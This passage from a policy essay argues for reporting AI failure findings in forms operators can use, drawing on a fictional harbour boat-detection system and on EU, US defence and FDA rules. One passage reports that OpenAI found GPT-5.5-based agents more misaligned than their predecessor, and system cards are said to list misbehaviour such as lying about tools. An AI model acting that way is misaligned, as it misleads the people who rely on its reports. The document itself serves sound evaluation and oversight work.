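| Not tested | Winter light, the west camera, larger boats, other harbours, and boats too small for the radar to pick up. |

The officer on watch needs only the condition and the instruction, which fit on a card beside the screen. The harbour master can use the rest of the report to decide whether the precaution is worth the trouble. Skerry missed 42 boats in low sun and about 58, or 2%, of the other 2,880 arrivals. Only 4% of boats arrived in low sun, but they made up about two fifths of the misses. One hour of radar watch on clear mornings covers that share.

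Here is a poor version of the same finding: "In testing, Skerry missed 64% of boats in difficult light. It detects 97% of boats overall. Users should remain alert."

Both figures are correct but misleading. The 64% comes from the 14 staged runs, which testers designed to make Skerry fail. The 97% is an average over all arrivals, which hides the weakness again. An officer who took "difficult light" to include dusk and darkness might watch the radar for more than half the day, or give up and never watch it. "Remain alert" doesn't specify an action, and a reader can't tell that the screen will probably show "clear". Without a version number, nobody will know next year whether the warning still applies.

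### The EU's instructions for use

The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to give written instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state the system's accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. They must also cover circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and explain how people are to oversee the system.

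These duties include the condition and the consequence, but a maker could apparently comply without saying how far accuracy falls. For example, Skerry's maker could state that the system detects 97% of boats and that low sun may reduce this. Article 13 requires makers to report performance on particular groups of people "when appropriate", but has no similar requirement for light, weather or equipment. It also doesn't mention margins of error or require a list of what the maker did not test. The word "foreseeable" gives makers some reason to search for weaknesses, since they can't simply claim not to have known about an obvious one.

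The duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for systems under the product laws in Annex I. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to the wording of Article 13.

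### Defence test reports

In the US military, operational testers examine how a system performs in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can understand, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers systems with AI, comes closer to operators' needs because it requires testers to check how users cope with the system. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. They must also evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time, whether their instructions are good enough, and the possible consequences of errors.

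Under the manual, testers also strengthen the evidence behind a finding by keeping an independent set of data that the developer never sees. This set must include cases unlike those in training. The test strategy must contain model cards, short documents on a model's abilities, limits and measured performance.

*DoDI 5000.98* (2024), a companion document from the Department of Defense, covers the reports themselves. It requires testers to record the test conditions, how they collected the data, the test's limits, the results, and recommendations that serve both the purchase decision and users' needs. The readers it names are the head of the military service, the program manager and, for programs under special oversight, the department's director of operational testing. It does not require anyone to send the report to the system's operators.

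That person depends on training and manuals that someone else writes. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.96* (2024), which covers software, requires testers to judge whether the process for updating both keeps up with each development cycle. They also assess how defects and their workarounds affect daily operations. A good process could turn a test finding into a card beside the screen, but testers have no set format for that card and don't have to confirm that it includes the failure rate.

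| Part of a finding | EU instructions for use | US defence testing |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Known and foreseeable circumstances | Test conditions |
| Behaviour and any sign | No specific duty | Testers assess whether users can predict and recognise it |
| Failure rate in the condition | For groups of people, "when appropriate" | Data and evaluation, in no set form |
| How testers found it | Information on test data, "when appropriate" | Method of data collection |
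| Consequence | Risks to health, safety and rights | Testers assess consequences of errors |
| What to do | Measures for human oversight | Recommendations |
| Version | No specific duty | Test plans track versions |
| What nobody tested | No specific duty | Limits of the test |

The manual's largest gap is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that military decision-support systems already rely partly on commercial frontier models, and that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover these systems. They want suppliers to declare any limits on how far people can interpret the systems.

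These documents have changed little since 2024. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries from April 2026, still lists the December 2024 version of the reporting instruction. But a law Congress enacted in December 2025 sets up a team to oversee the assessment of AI models across the department and requires it to assess major systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The team has until June 2027 to write a common framework with standards for performance and testing, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. That framework could require findings in a form operators can use.

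### Medical labels

American rules require prescription medical devices to have labelling that describes relevant hazards, contraindications and precautions for clinicians. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in draft guidance of January 2025 that labelling for AI devices also describe the model's inputs and outputs, the data behind it, its performance and its known limitations.

FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. A label can list only the limitations that someone has looked for, so a hospital may also receive a well-written label based entirely on old records from elsewhere. For the Epic sepsis model, the most useful additions would have been Epic's definition of sepsis and the alert threshold that suited each hospital.

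### System cards and published forecasts

When developers release a language model, they usually publish a system card that describes their tests and the risks they found. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it bases its cards and launch decisions on tests with challenging prompts. Customers can use the results to compare how two models handle the same hard cases, but not to estimate how often either will fail in use.

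Many categories in the cards name a kind of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools. The cards would be more useful if they also listed the kinds of request that trigger each one, so that a customer's staff knew what to watch for.

Developers could also publish forecasts like those Williams and colleagues registered for GPT-5.4. They would print each forecast in the system card beside the old model's rate, then add the observed rate a few months later.

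OpenAI judges its forecasts by whether the list of misbehaviours missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rate was to the actual one. Customers would want all three checks. A developer scored only on staying below its forecasts could do well by predicting high rates, so the score should penalise errors in both directions.

Operators can also receive forecasts of a model's behavior before they start using it. OpenAI used employees' past coding sessions to simulate how agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, and GPT-5.5 proved more misaligned than its predecessor in most categories. Staff could have received that finding as an advance warning.

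A published forecast would need a warning about its accuracy, because OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times the typical one. Forecasts also leave out very rare misbehaviour, so a card should still include results from tests that provoke failures, and label the two kinds of result. Outsiders would also have to trust the published outcomes unless an independent auditor checked them.

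### Results for every case

In "Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI" (*Science*, 2023), Burnell and colleagues argued that averages and a lack of access to the underlying results keep people from understanding what AI systems can do. They asked researchers to break performance down by features of the test cases and to publish the result for each case.

Case-level results let readers look for weaknesses that the testers didn't consider. For Skerry, the file would have 720 rows, one for each boat, with the time, the height of the sun, the boat's length and distance, and whether the alarm sounded. A harbour where most small boats are inflatable could check the rows for inflatables and might find that Skerry misses them in any light, which the finding alone wouldn't show.

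A file of cases can't replace the finding, because an officer on watch won't analyse 720 rows. Publishing the file can also expose private information in conversations and medical records, which is one reason OpenAI reports only totals from its users' chats. Test questions also lose their value once developers can train on them. A developer can reduce both problems by letting approved auditors work with the full file and publishing only a smaller sample.

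Such access also helps buyers judge whether the testers did enough. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) concludes that operators have as much say as developers and testers in how much testing is enough. Operators can judge that only if they know what the testers left out.

### Who should see a finding

Publishing a blind spot helps attackers exploit it. Suppose a smuggler wants to enter Skerry's harbour unnoticed. Skerry has a 3.3% chance of missing him if he arrives at a random time, but a 35% chance if he reads the finding and arrives in low sun.

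But the harbour also learns from the finding that it should watch the radar. If officers then catch nine of every ten boats that Skerry misses in low sun, the smuggler's chance of getting through falls to 3.5%, about where it started. Publication does the most harm when attackers can read a finding but operators haven't yet acted on it, so testers should tell operators first.

Under a tiered system of reports, operators would immediately receive the condition under which the system fails, the failure rate and the instruction on what to do. Regulators and independent testers would also receive the case-level results. The public would learn that the system has a weakness and how serious it is, and would get the exact condition after a delay. Security researchers similarly give a software company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it. The Department of Defense already restricts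 test data to people with the right clearance and a need to know.

The argument against tiers is that they tend to leave out people who need the warning. The bus drivers and children in Atlanta were not Waymo's customers, so a report restricted to operators would have stayed inside the company. Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to. A smuggler could find Skerry's weakness by watching the harbour for a few weeks, and anyone can cheaply search a public chatbot for failures. Leaks are also likely when there are many customers, and a leaked warning reaches attackers without informing the public.

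A repair deadline also works less well for learned systems than for ordinary software, because the developer may not know how to remove the weakness. Delaying publication indefinitely would then hide the weakness from the people at risk for as long as the system stays in use. Publishing on schedule would be reasonable if operators have a workaround. If they don't, they should stop using the system in the condition where it fails.

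Whether to delay disclosing a blind spot depends largely on whether anyone can gain by choosing or creating the condition that triggers it. Nobody can create fog or profit from a car's failure to stop for a school bus, so keeping such failures secret protects only the developer. But a smuggler can choose when to arrive, and the author of a malicious prompt can choose every word. Delay makes sense for weaknesses that people can exploit in this way, as long as everyone exposed to harm is still told what to do.

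Developers also worry that rivals could quote their published failure rates in advertising. The worry has some basis, because a developer that searches hard will report more blind spots than one that barely looks. Secrecy would remove that disadvantage but also leave buyers unable to compare products. Buyers could instead require every bidder to run the same tests. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), an American think tank's study of military testing, recommends contracts that require sharing information about a system's design and engineering. A similar clause could cover known blind spots.

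The developer shouldn't be the only one to decide a finding's disclosure tier, because it has commercial reasons to call an embarrassing weakness dangerous to disclose. A regulator or an outside reviewer could set the tier and the date the restriction ends.

### Updates, withdrawals and reports from operators

Each finding needs a number and a status, such as open, repaired or withdrawn, so that an operator can tell whether a precaution still applies. After an update, testers should rerun the old cases and then collect new ones before they call a weakness repaired. Suppose Skerry's new version, 4.3, detects the first 60 small boats that arrive in low sun. By the rule of three, it could still be missing up to 5% of such boats, more than twice the ordinary miss rate. The testers would need 150 boats without a miss to bring that limit down to 2%, which would take about ten weeks at the spring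 rate. Until then, officers should keep watching the radar.

An update can also create new blind spots, so the report on version 4.3 should list the old findings testers have repeated and the conditions they have checked again. Quick releases make this difficult. The Department of Defense wants software test reports short enough to keep pace with releases, and it has testers evaluate how well a program can return to an earlier version if the new one causes trouble.

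Testers sometimes have to withdraw a finding. If a report blamed low sun for the misses on a harbour's east camera, but salt on the lens had caused most of them, the harbour would need a cleaning schedule instead of a morning radar watch. The maker should send the withdrawal to everyone who received the original finding and explain the mistake. If it only deletes the finding from a website, officers may keep following the old advice on the card beside the screen for years.

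Operators need a way to report failures to the maker, as the patrol officer did with the dinghy. A useful report gives the time, the system version, what the operator saw and what the system displayed. These reports alone can't provide a failure rate, so the maker should also log how often the system operates in each condition.

Warning operators about a blind spot distorts which failures they report. Once officers watch the radar at sunrise, they will notice more of the boats that Skerry misses then, but not the ones it misses at noon. Some operators will also stop reporting a problem once they have learned to work around it, which can make it look as if the problem has been fixed. Testers can correct for both effects by checking a random sample of arrivals at all hours against the radar.

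The Department of Defense already requires program managers to keep a list of deficiencies, review it regularly and set triggers for re-evaluating a system, such as the passage of time or a change of mission. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended revising test policies to require continuous input from end users, among other changes. The department fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. In 2026, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print Final*, a proposal for the next defence bill, included a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

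People who don't work for the operator should also be able to report failures. A ferry captain, for instance, may see a dinghy that both Skerry and the harbour staff missed.
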